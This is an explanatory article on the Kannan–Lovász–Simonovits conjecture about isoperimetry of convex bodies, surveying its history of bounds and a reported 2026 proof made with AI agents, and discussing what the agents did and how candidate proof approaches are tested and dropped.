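# How AI agents were used to prove the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture

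## What is the KLS conjecture, and how much of it was proved before October 2026?

The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits (KLS) conjecture concerns how hard it is to cut a high-dimensional convex body into two large pieces. Ravi Kannan, László Lovász and Miklós Simonovits posed it in 1995. Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang proved it in October 2026 in *An $O(1)$ Bound for the KLS Constant*, with the help of AI agents that proposed mathematical ideas and checked intermediate reasoning across more than 100 candidate approaches. Two other teams published proofs in the same month.

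An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, with tools and memory, so that it can work on a task over many steps. Language models can write convincing proofs that are wrong, so their proofs have to be checked. In informal verification, a person or another model reads a proof in ordinary mathematical language and looks for gaps. In formal verification, the proof is written in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. Fatigue and persuasive writing don't affect this check, but someone must first write out every step, including those a specialist would accept without proof. Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) used formal verification on a large scale in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. Their best agent settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A much simpler agent, which only alternated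 between writing a proof and running Lean on it, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones.

### The conjecture

A dumbbell made of two large rooms joined by a narrow corridor has a bottleneck. If each room has volume 1 and the corridor has a cross-section of area ε, a wall of area ε separates the rooms, and ε can be as small as one likes. A convex body has no such corridor, because the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. But it can be long and thin, like a needle, and then a small cut across the middle divides it evenly. Squashing the needle along its length fixes this, whereas no stretching or squashing removes the dumbbell's bottleneck. The conjecture is that once a convex body has the right proportions, no small cut divides it evenly, however many dimensions it has.

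The exact statement concerns probability measures. A measure on $\mathbb{R}^n$ is log-concave if its density has the form $e^{-V}$ with $V$ convex. The uniform distribution on a convex body qualifies (let $V$ be infinite outside the body), and so does any Gaussian. A measure is isotropic if it has mean zero and the identity matrix as covariance, which means variance 1 in every direction; a linear change of coordinates and a shift always achieve this. For a set $A$, write $\mu(A)$ for its mass and $\mu^+(\partial A)$ for the mass per unit thickness of a thin layer along its boundary. Then define

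$$\frac{1}{\psi_\mu}=\inf_A \frac{\mu^+(\partial A)}{\min\{\mu(A),\,1-\mu(A)\}},\qquad \psi_n=\sup_\mu \psi_\mu,$$

where the supremum runs over all isotropic log-concave measures in $n$ dimensions. The infimum is the Cheeger constant, the price of the cheapest cut relative to the smaller piece it leaves. A large $\psi_\mu$ therefore means a bad bottleneck. The number $\psi_n$ is the KLS constant, and the conjecture is that $\psi_n\le C$ for a single $C$ and every $n$.

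Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits thought of the conjecture in terms of flat cuts. *The Localization Method for High-dimensional Inequalities* (Kook and Vempala, 2025) gives that version, which says that for any log-concave distribution in any dimension, some half-space (everything on one side of a hyperplane) is within a universal constant factor of the best possible cut. This is the same claim because flat cuts that divide an isotropic log-concave measure in half have about the same boundary measure in every dimension. The boundary measure of such a cut depends only on the projection of the measure onto a line perpendicular to the hyperplane. That projection is also log-concave with variance 1, and every one-dimensional distribution of this kind has a density at the median that lies between two fixed positive numbers. The remaining question is whether some curved cut could have a far smaller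 boundary measure.

The Poincaré form uses functions in place of sets. The Poincaré constant $C_P(\mu)$ is the smallest $C$ for which

$$\mathrm{Var}_\mu(f)\le C\;\mathbb{E}_\mu|\nabla f|^2$$

holds for every locally Lipschitz function $f$. In the dumbbell, let $f$ be −1 in one room and +1 in the other, with the whole climb inside the corridor. Its variance is about 1, yet its gradient vanishes except on a sliver of the mass, so $C$ has to be enormous. In this form the conjecture is that $C_P(\mu)\le C$ for every isotropic log-concave $\mu$. The two constants track each other closely. Letwin (2026), in *The KLS constant is $O(\log^{1/4} n)$*, quotes the comparison

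$$\frac14\le\frac{\psi_\mu^2}{C_P(\mu)}\le\pi .$$

$C_P$ is the square of $\psi$ up to a small factor, so a bound of order $\log n$ on $C_P$ is equivalent to a bound of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ on $\psi_n$. Papers on the subject use both quantities, so it helps to check which one a bound refers to.

*Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec, 2026) lists a third equivalent form: any function that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance differs from its mean by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-ct}$. It also gives a version for measures that need not be isotropic, in which $C_P(\mu)$ for every log-concave measure lies between the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix and a constant times that eigenvalue. The lower bound comes from applying the Poincaré inequality to linear functions, so the conjecture implies that linear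 functions are within a constant factor of the worst case.

The conjecture is much stronger than an older bound. In 1960 Payne and Weinberger proved that the uniform measure on a convex body has $C_P\le \mathrm{diam}^2/\pi^2$. The squared diameter is of order $n$ for an isotropic cube and $n^2$ for an isotropic simplex, so their bound gets weaker as the dimension grows. It depends only on the distance between the two farthest points, whereas Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits proposed that what matters is where most of the mass lies.

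### Random walks, and two weaker conjectures

The conjecture came out of computing. To draw a random point from a convex body in a thousand dimensions, a program takes a random walk, because a grid over the body would have more cells than any machine could hold. In the ball walk, whose analysis Kook and Vempala name as the original motivation for the conjecture, the program picks a random point in a small ball around its current position and moves there if the point is inside the body. After enough steps, the position is close to uniformly distributed. The number of steps needed depends on bottlenecks. In a dumbbell shape, for example, the walk stays in one end for a very long time before it enters the narrow bar that leads to the other.

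Li and Zadik (2026), in *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation*, point out that the Poincaré constant also controls how fast the Langevin diffusion converges. This diffusion is a continuous process that drifts towards regions of high density while random noise perturbs it. Under suitable assumptions, they note, its convergence yields sampling algorithms whose running time is polynomial in $n$, in $C_P$ and in a few parameters for smoothness, starting point and accuracy. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, add that KLS bounds enter the running time of algorithms that compute the volume of a convex body. A constant bound on $C_P$ removes the dimension from one factor in these running times, but the other factors still grow with $n$.

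A proof of the KLS conjecture would also settle two other problems. The thin-shell conjecture is that an isotropic log-concave random vector $X$ has $\mathrm{Var}(|X|^2)\le Cn$, so that most of its mass sits in a shell of constant width around the sphere of radius $\sqrt n$. KLS implies this because the Poincaré inequality, applied to $f(x)=|x|^2$, gives $\mathrm{Var}(|X|^2)\le 4n\,C_P(\mu)$. Bourgain's slicing problem asks whether every convex body of volume one has a flat slice whose $(n-1)$-dimensional volume exceeds a universal constant, and a positive answer follows from the thin-shell conjecture. Klartag and Lehec proved both while KLS, the strongest of the three statements, was still open. Kook and Vempala date the slicing proof to December 2024 and the thin-shell proof to July 2025.

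### From $\sqrt n$ to $\sqrt{\log n}$

In their 1995 paper, Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits proved $\psi_n\le C\sqrt n$. They used localization, which reduces an inequality in $n$ dimensions to one in a single variable. If the inequality fails for some body, a hyperplane can split the body so that the inequality still fails on one of the halves. Repeating this with that half leaves a needle in the limit, and the one-dimensional inequality there can be checked by hand. The resulting bound depends on the needle's length, and the $\sqrt n$ appears because an isotropic measure in $n$ dimensions has its mass at a distance of about $\sqrt n$ from the centre. Bobkov's 2007 work, together with a thin-shell estimate that Guédon and Milman proved in 2011, lowered the exponent of $n$ to 5/12.

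Ronen Eldan then replaced the hard cuts by soft, random ones, and nearly all later progress on the general conjecture rests on his method, stochastic localization. One way to picture it is as a guessing game. Draw a hidden point $X$ from $\mu$ and reveal it gradually through noise: at time $t$ an observer sees $\theta_t=tX+B_t$, where $B_t$ is a Brownian motion. Let $\mu_t$ be the distribution of $X$ given what the observer has seen so far. As *Improved Bounds for the Entropic Central Limit Theorem in the Log-Concave Case* (2026) sets out, the density of $\mu_t$ is the density of $\mu$ multiplied by

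$$\exp\!\big(\langle x,\theta_t\rangle-\tfrac t2|x|^2\big)$$

and normalised. At time zero this is $\mu$ itself. As $t$ grows, $\mu_t$ closes in on a single point.

The term $-\tfrac t2|x|^2$ makes $\mu_t$ more sharply peaked than a general log-concave measure, and a classical theorem then gives $C_P(\mu_t)\le 1/t$ in any dimension. So $\mu_t$ has no bad bottleneck. The next step is to transfer this to $\mu$, which is the average of $\mu_t$ over the noise. Take a set $A$ that holds half the mass of $\mu$. Its mass $\mu_t(A)$ moves randomly away from one half, at a speed controlled by the covariance of $\mu_t$. If at time $t$ there is still a fair chance that $\mu_t(A)$ lies between one quarter and three quarters, then the boundary of $A$ must have mass of order at least $\sqrt t$ under $\mu_t$, and after averaging the same holds for $\mu$. The strength of this bound depends on how long the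 covariance, which starts as the identity, takes to grow too large. If it did not do so before some fixed time, the same in every dimension, the conjecture would follow.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan give a detailed account of the bounds that resulted from this. Eldan's method and the Guédon–Milman estimate together gave a bound of $n^{1/3}\sqrt{\log n}$. Lee and Vempala (2016), in *Eldan's Stochastic Localization and the KLS Conjecture*, improved it to $n^{1/4}$. This was the best bound until Yuansi Chen obtained the first one that grows more slowly than any positive power of $n$. Klartag and Lehec then reduced the bound to a power of $\log n$. Jambulapati, Lee and Vempala (2022) lowered that power in *A Slightly Improved Bound for the KLS Constant*, and Klartag lowered it much further in 2023.

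| Year | Authors | Bound on $\psi_n$, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Kannan, Lovász, Simonovits | $n^{1/2}$ |
| 2007–2011 | Bobkov; Guédon and Milman | $n^{5/12}$ |
| 2013 | Eldan | $n^{1/3}\sqrt{\log n}$ |
| 2016 | Lee and Vempala | $n^{1/4}$ |
| 2021 | Chen | $\exp(C\sqrt{\log n}\,\log\log n)=n^{o(1)}$ |
| 2022 | Klartag and Lehec | $(\log n)^5$ |
| 2022 | Jambulapati, Lee and Vempala | $(\log n)^{3.2226}$ |
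| 2023 | Klartag | $(\log n)^{1/2}$ |
| July 2026 | Letwin | $(\log n)^{1/4}$ |

These bounds describe growth rates, not numerical values. Most of the constants in front are unspecified, and even without them $(\log n)^5$ falls permanently below $n^{1/4}$ only when $n$ passes roughly $10^{39}$. Chen's result and the one by Klartag and Lehec mattered because they made it believable that the dependence on dimension would disappear.

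In 2023, Klartag used a sharper way of getting from $\mu_t$ back to $\mu$. He improved an inequality of Lichnerowicz to show that the Poincaré constant of $\mu_t$ is at most $\sqrt{\|\mathrm{Cov}(\mu_t)\|/t}$, where $\|\cdot\|$ denotes the largest eigenvalue. This bound is far better than $1/t$ when $t$ is small and the covariance stays moderate. Using it requires controlling the covariance, and the third moments of $\mu_t$ determine how the covariance changes.

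### The third-moment bound of July 2026

For an isotropic log-concave vector $X$ and a unit vector $\theta$, form the matrix

$$M=\mathbb{E}\big[\langle X,\theta\rangle\,X\otimes X\big],$$

whose entries are the third moments $\mathbb{E}[\langle X,\theta\rangle X_iX_j]$. It measures how lopsided the distribution is along $\theta$, and for a measure that is symmetric about the origin it is zero. Eldan introduced the parameter $\kappa_n$, the largest value that the Hilbert–Schmidt norm of $M$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) takes over all such $X$ and $\theta$. Letwin traces Klartag's inequalities and reads off

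$$C_P(\mu)\le C\,\kappa_n\sqrt{\log n}.$$

Applying the Poincaré inequality to quadratic functions easily shows that $\kappa_n$ is at most twice the square root of the largest Poincaré constant in dimension $n$. With that bound, the formula gives only Klartag's $C_P\le C\log n$. Improving on this required a bound on $\kappa_n$ that didn't rely on the Poincaré constant.

Much of the work for this appeared in July 2026. Chen and Klartag (2026), in *Digesting the proof of the sharp thin-shell inequality*, proved $\mathrm{Var}(|X|^2)\le 8n$, where 8 is the best possible constant, and showed that the squares of all third moments $\mathbb{E}[X_iX_jX_k]$ add up to at most $4n$. That is an average of at most 4 per coordinate direction, but $\kappa_n$ depends on the worst direction, which could be far above the average. An adaptation of their argument bounds the worst direction as well. Bizeul (2026),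 in *Optimal MM\*, bounds for convex bodies*, wrote out a version that gives $\kappa_n^2\le16$, and Letwin, whom ChatGPT had pointed to a special case of the key estimate, proved the sharp form.

Letwin's theorem is the KLS conjecture for quadratic functions. For every symmetric matrix $M$,

$$\mathrm{Var}\langle MX,X\rangle\le 2\,\mathbb{E}\big|\nabla\langle MX,X\rangle\big|^2=8\|M\|_{HS}^2 .$$

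The constant 2 is sharp because a vector of independent exponential variables, shifted to have mean zero, attains it when $M$ is the identity. In the proof, Letwin represents $\mu$ as a moment measure, meaning the image of another measure with density $e^{-\varphi}$ under the gradient of the convex function $\varphi$. Letwin then twice differentiates the equation linking $\varphi$ to $\mu$ and uses the signs of the resulting terms.

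From there the bound on $\kappa_n$ takes a few lines. Let $M$ be the third-moment matrix for a direction $\theta$. By its definition,

$$\|M\|_{HS}^2=\mathbb{E}\big[\langle X,\theta\rangle\big(\langle MX,X\rangle-\mathrm{Tr}\,M\big)\big],$$

where subtracting the trace changes nothing because $\langle X,\theta\rangle$ has mean zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the square of the right-hand side by $\mathrm{Var}\langle X,\theta\rangle$, which is 1, times $\mathrm{Var}\langle MX,X\rangle$, which is at most $8\|M\|_{HS}^2$. Hence $\|M\|_{HS}^2\le8$ and $\kappa_n\le2\sqrt2$ in every dimension. Put this into the formula above, and $C_P\le C\sqrt{\log n}$, or $\psi_n\le C(\log n)^{1/4}$.

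This bound grows very slowly with $n$. The fourth root of the natural logarithm is below 2 when $n$ is a million and reaches 3 only near $n=10^{35}$. In August 2026 *Spectral and Isoperimetric Bounds on Flat Tori* (2026) described the conjecture as having "almost been fully resolved", which is a fair description of the bound's size but less fair to the difficulty of improving the method. By Letwin's time $\kappa_n$ was already a constant, so no better estimate of the third moments could remove the factor $\sqrt{\log n}$ beside it, which comes from the passage between $\mu_t$ and $\mu$. The October proofs took the July bound as the base case, but they also needed something beyond third moments. *A note on slicing* (2026) identifies what they share as an extension of the third-moment estimate to higher-order cumulants. The cumulants are the derivatives at zero of the logarithm of the moment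 generating function, and for a measure with mean zero the third cumulants are the third moments.

### The unconditional case

The full conjecture had already been proved for some families of measures. Kolesnikov and Milman had proved it for broad subclasses of generalised Orlicz balls, and it was also known for the $\ell_p^n$-balls, which include the Euclidean ball and the cube. At the end of September 2026, Mikulincer and Zadik (2026) proved it for a much larger family, the unconditional log-concave measures, in *A dimension-free bound for the isoperimetric constant of unconditional log-concave measures*. A measure is unconditional if its density stays the same when the sign of any coordinate is flipped. Klartag had shown in 2009 that $C_P$ is at most of order $(\log n)^2$ for isotropic measures of this kind, and later general bounds were stronger. Mikulincer and Zadik showed that $C_P$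 is at most a constant for these measures.

Mikulincer and Zadik's argument relies heavily on the reflections. In the unconditional case, the function that comes closest to violating the Poincaré inequality can be chosen to be odd in one coordinate and even in all the others. It therefore vanishes where that one coordinate is zero. They use this to get an extra positive term in the energy, after stretching the measure along each axis to keep the term finite. A naive count puts their constant near $10^{12}$. They report preliminary AI-assisted calculations that suggest it might come down to 8, and a simple example shows that it cannot be less than 2. General convex bodies lack these reflections, and the best bound for them was still $(\log n)^{1/4}$ at the end of September 2026.

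## What did the two authors do, what did the agents do, and which models were used?

The description of the agents' work as proposing ideas and verifying intermediate reasoning is only a paraphrased outline, so its exact verbs are weak evidence of what the agents did. It doesn't show whether a person or an agent found the decisive step, or which models were used.

### The two authors

Xinzhi Zhang is a Senior Researcher at Microsoft Research. Microsoft Research's announcement of 21 October, *Solving a 31-year-old grand challenge in mathematics* (2026), carries Zhang's byline, so it is a first-hand account and not an independent one. The forum user BenLurkin (2026) reposted its opening paragraphs under the same title. They credit the proof to "two researchers, including Xinzhi Zhang from the Machine Learning and Optimization group". WebsEdge's *Microsoft Research AI*, an older profile of that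 group, lists convex optimisation and probability among its research areas, and both are close to a conjecture about convex bodies and random walks.

Those paragraphs don't name the other author, Zhao Song, and the paper's public listing gives no affiliation for either of them. The phrase "two researchers, including" would fit whether Song worked at a university, at another company or elsewhere in Microsoft. The evidence therefore supports calling it a proof by two people, at least one of whom works at Microsoft Research, but not "Microsoft's proof". Zhang's job also doesn't show whose models the agents ran on, since a Microsoft researcher can use another company's models.

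The listing gives little information about how Song and Zhang divided the work. Their names are in alphabetical order, as is usual in mathematics, so Song's coming first doesn't show who did more. Zhang uploaded the paper, but that doesn't show who wrote it.

### What "proposing ideas" can cover

An idea in mathematics can be anything from a hint to a finished argument. By July 2026 the third moments of an isotropic log-concave measure were under control, and an agent might have suggested looking at higher moments next. A specialist who had read the July papers could have thought of that direction without help.

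A precise statement to prove is much more useful. Suppose we want to control a function near zero by bounding all its derivatives at zero. If the derivative of order $k$ is at most $C^k\,k!$, the Taylor series converges when $|z|<1/C$. If the only available bound is $(k!)^2$, the series may diverge everywhere except at zero. "Bound all the derivatives" describes both cases, so much of the idea is in finding a bound that grows slowly enough to be useful and can still be proved.

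Then someone has to prove the statement. The suggestion and the proof can come from different sources, as Letwin's use of ChatGPT in July shows.

An agent could have proposed any of several ideas in Song and Zhang's proof. One is Song and Zhang's criterion involving high-order derivatives of tilt averages, which Bizeul and colleagues single out as crucial. (A tilt average is the mean of a function after the measure is reweighted by $e^{\langle z,x\rangle}$, viewed as a function of $z$.) *Convexity, the spectrum of free Laplacians and geometric consequences* (2026) describes the proof as alternating between two kinds of estimate, and an agent could have proposed either kind or the plan of alternating between them. One kind bounds the variance of polynomials. The other uses curvature, roughly how sharply peaked a measure is, to bound the spectral gap, which is the reciprocal of the Poincaré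 constant.

The agents could also have proposed none of these. It would still be true that they proposed ideas if all their suggestions had failed and Song and Zhang had found the working route themselves. It is also possible that an agent supplied the criterion and its proof, and that the authors recognised what they had. Bizeul and colleagues write that the conjecture "poses little challenge for contemporary AI tools", given recent progress on convex bodies. That makes a large contribution from the agents easier to believe, but it is a judgement about the problem's difficulty, made after Song and Zhang had found their criterion, and isn't evidence of what their agents did.

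### What "verifying intermediate reasoning" can cover

Intermediate reasoning is everything between the starting assumptions and the theorem, such as lemmas, estimates and the steps from one line to the next. Checking it early saves work, because anything built on a false lemma is wasted, and a quick refutation lets the searcher move on to another approach. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can still be useful for this, because a person can recheck any argument that passes.

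Checking steps one at a time is different from checking a proof, however, and two kinds of error show why.

A step in a proof can apply a true lemma to an object that doesn't meet its assumptions. For example, the exponential distribution with variance 1, shifted so that its mean is zero, is isotropic and log-concave. Multiplying its density by $e^{x/2}$ and normalising gives another shifted exponential distribution, but with variance 4, so a lemma about isotropic measures no longer applies. A checker that sees the lemma and the algebra, but not where the measure came from, could easily approve the step.

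Small losses can also add up. Suppose an argument makes repeated passes, and pass number $k$ multiplies the bound by $1+1/k$. Each factor is harmless and the later ones are very close to 1. After $m$ passes, though, the total factor is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{m}\Big(1+\frac1k\Big)=m+1,$$

which is unbounded if the number of passes grows with the dimension. With $1+1/k^2$ in place of $1+1/k$, the product would stay below 3.7 however many passes there were. A checker looking at a single pass would find nothing wrong in either case. The difference appears only when someone multiplies all the factors together, and for a conjecture whose whole content is that a bound doesn't depend on $n$, this is a serious thing to miss. (The numbers here are an illustration and don't come from Song and Zhang's proof.)

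The statement that agents verified intermediate reasoning doesn't mean that they certified the finished proof or that Song and Zhang left the checking to them. It also doesn't establish how independent the checks were. A model that reviews its own argument may repeat the misunderstanding that produced it, while a separate agent that sees only the claim and the proof is more likely to notice the error. It isn't clear which arrangement Song and Zhang used.

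### Who chose the problem, judged the ideas and wrote the paper

The outline does not specify whether a person or an agent chose the problem. The KLS conjecture was famous and 31 years old, so finding it did not require an AI system. The choice of starting literature is more interesting, because a person or an agent had to recognize that the July bound could serve as the base case. The finished proof shows that the bound can serve this purpose, but it does not show whether a person or an agent recognized this.

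Judging an approach also takes more than verifying its steps. A calculation can be correct in every line and still give only a bound that Klartag already had in 2023. Deciding whether to spend another week on it or stop requires a sense of how much the estimate could be improved. The agents checked intermediate steps, but that doesn't show who made these decisions.

The public record of the writing gives only dates and sizes. Zhang submitted version 1 on the morning of 1 October and version 2 on the evening of 4 October (both in universal time). The bound in version 1 still grew with the dimension, though extremely slowly, while version 2 has the constant bound. Version 2 is 140 pages long, and its files are about three and a half times the size of version 1's. A model may have drafted the large amount of text added in those three and a half days, or the authors may have had much of it ready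 before they posted version 1. File sizes can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Models, tools, time and cost

The paper's abstract, its public listing and the opening paragraphs of Microsoft's announcement don't mention AI, so they don't identify the models or their versions, describe the agent software, or give the number of agents, their running time or their cost. Microsoft Research did file the announcement under artificial intelligence as well as mathematics. The missing details may appear in the body of the paper or later in the announcement, so their absence from these sources doesn't suggest that the authors withheld anything.

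The number of approaches doesn't give the number of agents, because one agent could have tried 100 routes in turn, or many agents could have worked together on one. The published proof relies on results from July, so the authors can't have completed it in that form before then, at most three months before version 1. They may have started much earlier, though, and the dates don't show how many hours the agents ran.

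There is no good basis for estimating the cost either. The figure for the Erdős problems doesn't apply here, because those agents wrote formal proofs that Lean could automatically reject if they were wrong. The cost of that work also depended on the agent's design, so another team would need to know how the agents' work was organised, as well as which model they ran on, to repeat Song and Zhang's search.

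## How were more than 100 approaches tried, and how were the failed ones dropped?

The figure of more than 100 approaches comes from the same paraphrased outline as the description of the agents' work, without a definition of "approach". It doesn't appear in the abstract or public listing of Song and Zhang's paper, or in the opening paragraphs of Microsoft Research's announcement. Those sources also don't include a list of failed approaches, a log of the search or a rule for dropping an approach. The count is little more than a rough sign of how widely Song and Zhang searched.

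The literature on the conjecture contains tests that any proposed proof must pass. Anyone can apply these tests, but there is no evidence that Song and Zhang's agents did. Teams working on other problems have also published how their AI systems reject wrong ideas.

### What counts as one approach

A hundred approaches could be a hundred different strategies or one strategy with a hundred settings. The proof by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, which gives $C_P\le25$ for every isotropic log-concave measure, involves both kinds of choice. One step needs a positive, decreasing, concave auxiliary function, which they build by inverting a quadratic polynomial in one case and a cubic polynomial in all the others. If a team had tried fifty formulas before finding one that worked, an automatic log might record fifty approaches, while a mathematician would probably call it one.

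Their choice of polynomials is a larger matter. The proof starts from the constant 1 and repeatedly integrates, subtracting the mean each time. For a one-dimensional measure with mean zero and variance 1 this produces

$$1,\qquad x,\qquad \frac{x^2-1}{2},\qquad \frac{x^3-3x-\mathbb{E}X^3}{6},$$

and so on. These are the Appell polynomials, and the derivative of each is the one before it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan remark that orthogonal polynomials were also possible in principle, but that these need not have the derivative property. A short calculation shows how soon they lose it. Write $\gamma=\mathbb{E}X^3$. The orthogonal polynomial of degree two is $x^2-\gamma x-1$, and its derivative, $2x-\gamma$, is a multiple of $x$ only when $\gamma=0$. For an exponential distribution shifted to have mean zero, $\gamma$ is 2. Someone could try orthogonal polynomials and give up on them within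 minutes, and it would be fair to list this as a failed approach next to one that had taken weeks.

The count also doesn't show how different the approaches were. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 2% chance of working. If the chances are independent, a hundred approaches give an 87% chance of at least one success. If the hundred fall into five families whose members all succeed or fail together, the chance drops to about 10%. Routes to the KLS conjecture come in families like this. Many use stochastic localization, for example, and can lose the same factor at the same step.

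Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe one of their superseded approaches in a footnote. It used Stein kernels, which describe through an integration-by-parts formula how far a measure is from a Gaussian, and it gave a bound on $\psi_n$ that grew like the fourth root of the iterated logarithm of the dimension. If the iterated logarithm means $\log^* n$, the number of times one must apply the logarithm to $n$ before the result is at most 1, then it equals 3 for every $n$ from 16 to about 3.8 million, and 4 from there until $n$ has more than 1.6 million digits. The fourth root of 4 is about 1.41, so this factor is smaller than 1.5 in any dimension a computer will ever handle. But it still grows without limit, and the conjecture requires a bound that doesn't depend on $n$. Numerical experiments could not have revealed this fault, so someone had to find it by working out how the bound in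 the argument depends on $n$.

### Factors that grow with the dimension

One way to test an approach before developing it is to assume that its main ingredient is as good as it could be and see what result follows.

Eldan's passage from the thin-shell conjecture to KLS is a good case. Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the largest value of $\mathrm{Var}(|X|^2)/k$ over isotropic log-concave vectors in $k$ dimensions, so that the thin-shell conjecture says $\sigma_k$ stays bounded. Eldan proved that

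$$\psi_n^2\le C\,\log n\,\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sigma_k^2}{k}.$$

The estimate of Guédon and Milman puts $\sigma_k$ at order $k^{1/3}$ or below. The sum is then of order $n^{2/3}$, which gives the bound $n^{1/3}\sqrt{\log n}$ that *Eldan's Stochastic Localization and the KLS Conjecture* set out to improve. If the thin-shell conjecture is true, every $\sigma_k$ is at most a constant, but the sum $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$ is still about $\log n$, so the inequality gives $\psi_n\le C\log n$. Even the best possible thin-shell estimate can't give a better bound by this route.

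An agent that proposed to prove KLS by combining the thin-shell theorem with Eldan's inequality would have been proposing a failed approach, even though both results are true. Bizeul and colleagues describe Eldan's result as a partial converse to the fact that KLS implies thin shell. It is only partial because it loses logarithmic factors. Klartag and Lehec's proof of the thin-shell conjecture in July 2025 was a major result, but combining it with Eldan's inequality gives a weaker bound than the $\sqrt{\log n}$ Klartag had proved two years earlier.

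Losing a factor isn't always a reason to drop a route. Letwin's argument of July 2026 lost a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$ in $C_P$, but its third-moment estimate became the starting point for the October proofs. Version 1 of Song and Zhang's paper also had a growing factor, and a constant bound replaced it within days. It helps to know where a factor enters and whether that step could be done differently.

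A bound can depend badly on curvature as well as on dimension. Many tools work only for densities $e^{-V}$ in which $V$ curves upwards at some minimum rate $a>0$ in every direction. The Brascamp–Lieb inequality, for instance, then gives $C_P\le 1/a$. The uniform measure on a convex body has no such curvature, because its density is flat inside the body. One can add some by multiplying the density by $e^{-a|x|^2/2}$ and normalising, but recovering the original measure means letting $a$ go to zero, which sends $1/a$ to infinity. So a second test is to check whether a bound stays finite in this limit.

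A proof can pass this test and still use $a$ throughout. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan study an operator $J$ that integrates fields with mean zero, and they show that $C_P\le1+\|J\|^2$. They suppose that $\|J\|^2$ is greater than 24 and construct a sequence of ratios, none of which can exceed $\|J\|^2$. From some point on, each ratio exceeds the one before it by at least $at^2/2$, where $t$ is a fixed number above 22.3. However small $a$ is, the ratios eventually exceed $\|J\|^2$, which is a contradiction, so $\|J\|^2\le24$. A smaller $a$ means that it takes more steps to reach the contradiction, but it doesn't change the bound of 24.

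The same proof uses compactness, a standard way of showing that a quantity reaches its maximum without calculating where. Compactness works in one dimension $n$ at a time, so any constant it gives may depend on $n$ in an unknown way. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use it only to show that a maximum exists, and their final bound contains none of its constants. If the bound had contained one, the proof would have shown only that $\psi_n$ is finite for each $n$, which Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits already knew in 1995.

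### Examples that refute a claim

Checking a proposed lemma on a measure for which the answer is known takes much less work than reading the lemma's proof. If the lemma is false for that measure, the proof must contain an error, and the lemma can be rejected without finding it.

The most useful example is the product of exponentials, a random vector whose coordinates are independent exponential variables, each shifted to have mean zero. Each coordinate satisfies $\mathbb{E}X_i^2=1$ and $\mathbb{E}X_i^4=9$, so $X_i^2$ has variance 8. Since the coordinates are independent, $\mathrm{Var}(|X|^2)$ is exactly $8n$, and a claimed thin-shell bound of $7n$ would be wrong in every dimension.

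The same vector limits how small the constant in the KLS conjecture can be. Take $f(x)=e^{sx_1}$ with $0<s<\frac12$. A direct calculation gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\mathbb{E}|\nabla f|^2}=\frac{1}{(1-s)^2}.$$

When $s$ is close to zero, $f$ is nearly linear and the ratio is close to 1. As $s$ approaches $\frac12$, the ratio approaches 4. So the best universal bound on $C_P$ lies between 4 and Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's upper bound of 25. If an agent returns a proof that $C_P\le3$ for all isotropic log-concave measures, it can be rejected immediately. Linear functions give a weaker test, because they only rule out constants below 1.

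Exponentials also rule out some approaches that try to prove something stronger than KLS. *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes* (2026) points out that the exponential measure satisfies a Poincaré inequality, so no such inequality can force tails to decay faster than exponentially. A stronger condition, the log-Sobolev inequality, does force Gaussian tails. Proving it with a single constant for every isotropic log-concave measure would prove KLS, but this stronger statement is false even in one dimension, because a shifted exponential variable exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-(t+1)}$, which is far more than any Gaussian tail allows when $t$ is large. Bizeul has conjectured a weaker version, in which the log-Sobolev inequality is required only when all linear functions have Gaussian tails. This avoids the counterexample by excluding the exponential, which a proof of KLS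 has to cover.

A similar check applies to the higher cumulants, which the October proofs use. The cumulant of order $m\ge2$ of a shifted exponential variable is $(m-1)!$. For a product of such variables and a unit vector $u$, the tensor of $m$-th cumulants with one index contracted against $u$ has norm exactly $(m-1)!$. Bizeul and colleagues prove that for every isotropic log-concave measure this norm is at most $K^{(m-1)/2}(m-1)!$ with a universal constant $K$. The example shows that the factorial is necessary, which rules out a bound of $K^m$ alone. Only the factor in front of the factorial could be smaller.

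The cube and the simplex rule out routes that depend on the distance to the farthest corner. An isotropic cube has side $2\sqrt3$ and squared diameter $12n$, so Payne and Weinberger's diameter bound gives $C_P\le12n/\pi^2$ for its Poincaré constant. The true value is $12/\pi^2$, about 1.22, in every dimension, because the Poincaré constant of a product is the largest constant among its factors. The bound is therefore too large by a factor of exactly $n$, and for the simplex the factor is even larger.

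The cube's weakness as a test case is its symmetry. All its third moments vanish, so testing a proof on the cube won't reveal a missing or miscalculated term that contains them. The simplex is lopsided, so testing on it does reveal such errors. Mikulincer and Zadik's reflection argument covers the cube but not the regular simplex, so someone trying to extend their method would learn more from the simplex than from the cube.

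A dumbbell is useful for the opposite reason. The conclusion is false for it, so a correct proof must use an assumption that a dumbbell doesn't satisfy. If every step still seems to work when a reader replaces the convex body with a dumbbell, at least one step is wrong. The reader may not know which one, but can look for the place where the proof should have used convexity.

Numerical experiments can refute a specific inequality, but they can't do much to support the theorem. A program can sample points from any of these measures and, for many cuts, estimate the size of the boundary relative to the smaller of the two sides. Each cut gives only an upper limit on the smallest possible ratio, and the difficulty of the conjecture is that some strange curved cut might have a smaller ratio than every cut tried. An approach that passes all the tests in this part may still be wrong, since a proof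 with a mistake in it can reach a true conclusion.

### A circular step, worked through

Circularity, where a step in an induction needs a bound that only a later step provides, is a harder fault to judge. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan encountered this problem and resolved it.

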